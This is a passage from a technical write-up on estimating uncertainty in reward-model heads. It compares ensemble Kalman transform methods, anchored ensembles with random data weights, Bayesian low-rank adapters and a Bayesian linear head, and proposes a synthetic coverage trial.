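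Pidstrigach and Reich (2021), in *Affine-invariant ensemble transform methods for logistic regression*, derived Kalman-like updates for the logistic loss itself. Bhandari, Pidstrigach and Reich (2023), in *Affine Invariant Ensemble Transform Methods to Improve Predictive Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, developed them further and applied them to the last layer of a network. For a reward head, let θ_j be the weights of member j, θ̄ their average and C their covariance across the ensemble. For comparison i, let p̄_i be the members' average probability for the recorded choice and w̄_i their average of p(1 − p). As an artificial time s runs from 0 to 1, the average and the deviations change at the rates

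dθ̄/ds = C Σ (1 − p̄_i) Δz_i

d(θ_j − θ̄)/ds = −½ C Σ w̄_i Δz_i Δz_iᵀ (θ_j − θ̄)

The first equation moves the average towards weights that explain the choices the ensemble got wrong. The second narrows the spread, most strongly where the members' predictions are close to 50/50. A short step ds applies a fraction ds of the likelihood, so the full run resembles ES-MDA with many small passes whose fractions add up to one. The factor ½ shrinks the deviations by the right amount, so no random noise is needed.

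An example with one weight, θ, and one comparison shows the difference. Suppose θ has prior mean 0 and variance 1, the two responses differ by Δz = 1, and the annotator picks the response that a positive θ favours.

| Method | Mean of θ afterwards | Variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Ensemble transform, many members | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| One Kalman step, error variance 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
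| One Kalman step, error variance 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.53 |

Even the ordinary Kalman step does well here if it uses the correct variance for a toss-up, but it does worse when the choices are lopsided. In the example with correctness and length, where annotators agree 88% of the time, 1,000 comparisons should reduce the variance of the sum of the weights to 0.0024. A fixed error variance of 0.25 would give 0.0056, and one of 0.07 would give 0.0016.

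The version just described has to start from the correct prior. Bhandari and colleagues prefer a second one, which includes the prior as an explicit term and can start anywhere. It runs until the members stop moving. If there are enough members to cover every direction, their covariance at that point is

C = (Σ w̄_i Δz_i Δz_iᵀ + C_M⁻¹)⁻¹

where C_M is again the prior covariance. This is the formula for the Bayesian linear head, except that the weights w̄_i are averages over the ensemble instead of values at the single best fit. For a linear head with a Gaussian prior, then, the ensemble should give almost the same answer as a Laplace approximation, which needs no ensemble.

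*Ensemble Kalman filter for uncertainty in human language comprehension* (Bhandari, Lopopolo et al., 2025) tried this sampler on the Sentence Gestalt model, a small network that reads a sentence word by word and answers questions about who did what to whom. The network fails on sentences such as "Every morning at breakfast the eggs would eat...", where it confidently takes the eggs to be the food, presumably because eggs never ate anything in its training data. People hesitate over sentences with reversed roles, but they misread them too. About a quarter of college students misinterpreted "The dog was bitten by the man".

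They trained the network normally, froze everything except the last layer and sampled that layer's weights with an ensemble, using the cruder form of dropout to let the ensemble leave the span of its initial members. The ensemble was more appropriately uncertain about ambiguous sentences than the ordinary network was. This is the closest thing to a frozen reward head in the Kalman literature, and the reversed sentences are properly off-distribution. The result is modest evidence for the method. The comparison was with a single network that can't express uncertainty about its weights, so several heads with different random starts might have done equally well. Resemblance to human hesitation also doesn't show that a stated 80% interval contains the truth 80% of the time.

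### What reward ensembles already share with randomized maximum likelihood

The penalty that holds each small head in *RewardUQ* near its random start does the same job as the prior draw in randomized maximum likelihood. Melikidze and colleagues use a similar penalty to stop their heads collapsing to one solution. Neither gives each head its own noisy copy of the data, which is the other half of the method. For a linear head, the loss for member j is in essence

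−Σ a_ij log σ(θᵀΔz_i) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_j⁰‖²

where θ_j⁰ is the random start and every a_ij equals 1. All heads fit the same comparisons, so nothing represents the chance that annotators might have chosen differently.

The effect is easy to calculate near the best fit. Along a direction where the comparisons supply information h, and with starting weights of variance 1/λ, the heads end with a variance of

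λ/(h + λ)²

while the correct value is 1/(h + λ). The two agree when h = 0, so the anchored heads are right about unseen directions. Elsewhere they are too narrow by a factor of λ/(h + λ). In the example with correctness and length, the variance of the well-measured sum would be about 850 times too small.

A developer can supply the missing half by giving each head its own random weights a_ij, drawn from a distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, this adds h to the numerator, and (λ + h)/(h + λ)² equals 1/(h + λ). Training each head on a different random half of the comparisons, and counting each comparison in that half twice, has nearly the same effect. Gleave and Irving trained their ensemble members on random halves. Both ingredients are thus in use, and combining them takes a few lines of code.

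The penalty also has to match the starting weights. *RewardUQ* averages the loss over n comparisons and divides the penalty by the number of parameters d, which is equivalent to a Gaussian prior with variance d/(2nλ) around each start. The starting weights can be draws from that prior only if they have the same variance. With a million parameters, 62,000 comparisons and λ = 1, the prior variance would be about 8, far above the usual variance of initial weights. *RewardUQ* chose its regularisation settings by validation performance, which gives no reason to expect the variances to match.

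### Bayesian low-rank adapters

Other work from 2026 places the uncertainty in small additions to a network's layers. A low-rank adapter leaves a layer's weight matrix frozen and adds a correction BA, in which A compresses the input to r numbers and B expands them to the size of the layer's output. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 8, the adapter has about 66,000 weights, compared with about 17 million in the full matrix.

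*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) attaches a random on-off switch to each of the r components. Training sets the probability that each switch is on, and the final prediction is an average over about ten random settings of the switches. This improved calibration on reasoning questions without reducing accuracy. *BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) adds noise to the entries of A in proportion to their size, with an overall scale that depends on the input. In predictions of an electronic property of porous materials, the single adapter's uncertainty tracked its errors better than the disagreement within a trained ensemble of adapters did.

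Both methods need far less computing than an ensemble, but both derive their uncertainty from what the adapter has already learned. Suppose a one-component adapter has learned from the usual pairs to weigh correctness and length equally. A long, wrong answer then gives it an input of −1 + 1 = 0. Turning the component on or off makes no difference, so the switches show no uncertainty about the response that the comparisons constrain least. The noise in *BaLoRA* would give that answer the same variance as a long, correct one, unless the input-dependent scale happened to separate them. The older Kalman methods have a slight advantage here because their starting directions are random draws from a prior, which include some along which the data never vary.

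Neither paper tested reward models or responses selected by a search, so their results on reasoning questions are weak evidence about the uncertainty that matters in optimisation.

### A trial on a reward head with frozen features

A linear reward head is the natural place to start, because it takes little compute to fit and theory predicts part of the answer. Researchers would run a language model once over about 60,000 pairs of responses and store the features, which take up about a gigabyte. They would then draw true weights from a known prior, use them to label the pairs under the Bradley–Terry model, and hide the weights. Since they know the true score of every response, they can measure coverage, the share of responses whose 80% interval contains the true score.

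The trial should include anchored heads with and without random data weights, the ensemble transform method with 100 and with 5,000 members, ES-MDA with a fixed error variance, and the Bayesian linear head. Heads that differ only in their seeds would give a baseline for current practice. A long Markov chain on the same posterior would distinguish sampling errors from errors caused by a badly chosen prior, as in the reservoir study by Iglesias and colleagues.

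The researchers would run each method with the prior that generated the truth, with a much narrower one and with a much wider one. To create off-distribution responses, they would hold out for testing every pair in which correctness and length favour different responses. A second test set would contain the responses that each ensemble ranks highest among, say, 1,000 candidates. All intervals should refer to centred scores.

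We can calculate coverage in advance for the example with correctness and length. The table assumes large ensembles, 1,000 comparisons and true weights drawn from the wide prior. Under the narrow prior, the variance of the difference between the weights is a hundredth of the correct value.

| Method | Sum of the weights (measured) | Difference (unseen), correct prior | Difference (unseen), narrow prior |
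|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored heads, same data | 4% | 80% | 10% |
| Anchored heads, random data weights | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Ensemble transform | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Bayesian linear head | 80% | 80% | 10% |

In the unseen direction, all four methods succeed with the correct prior and fail with the narrow one. A trial that compared algorithms under a single prior would not show this dependence on the prior. The calculation doesn't cover directions with little data or ensembles much smaller than the number of weights, so the experiment would be most informative in those cases.

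The number of hidden truths matters more than the number of test responses, because all responses scored in one run share the same true weights. With 400 truths, a coverage of 80% has a standard error of two percentage points. The researchers should also report the interval widths.

The formulas suggest that the Bayesian linear head will do as well as the best ensemble. If it does, an ensemble is unnecessary for a linear head. The next step would be to test heads with a hidden layer, where the posterior can have several peaks and the Laplace approximation may fail. After that, using labels from a gold reward model with different features would introduce model discrepancy, because no head could be exactly right. A few hundred human comparisons of short, correct answers with long, wrong ones could then test whether any of the priors resembles what people want.
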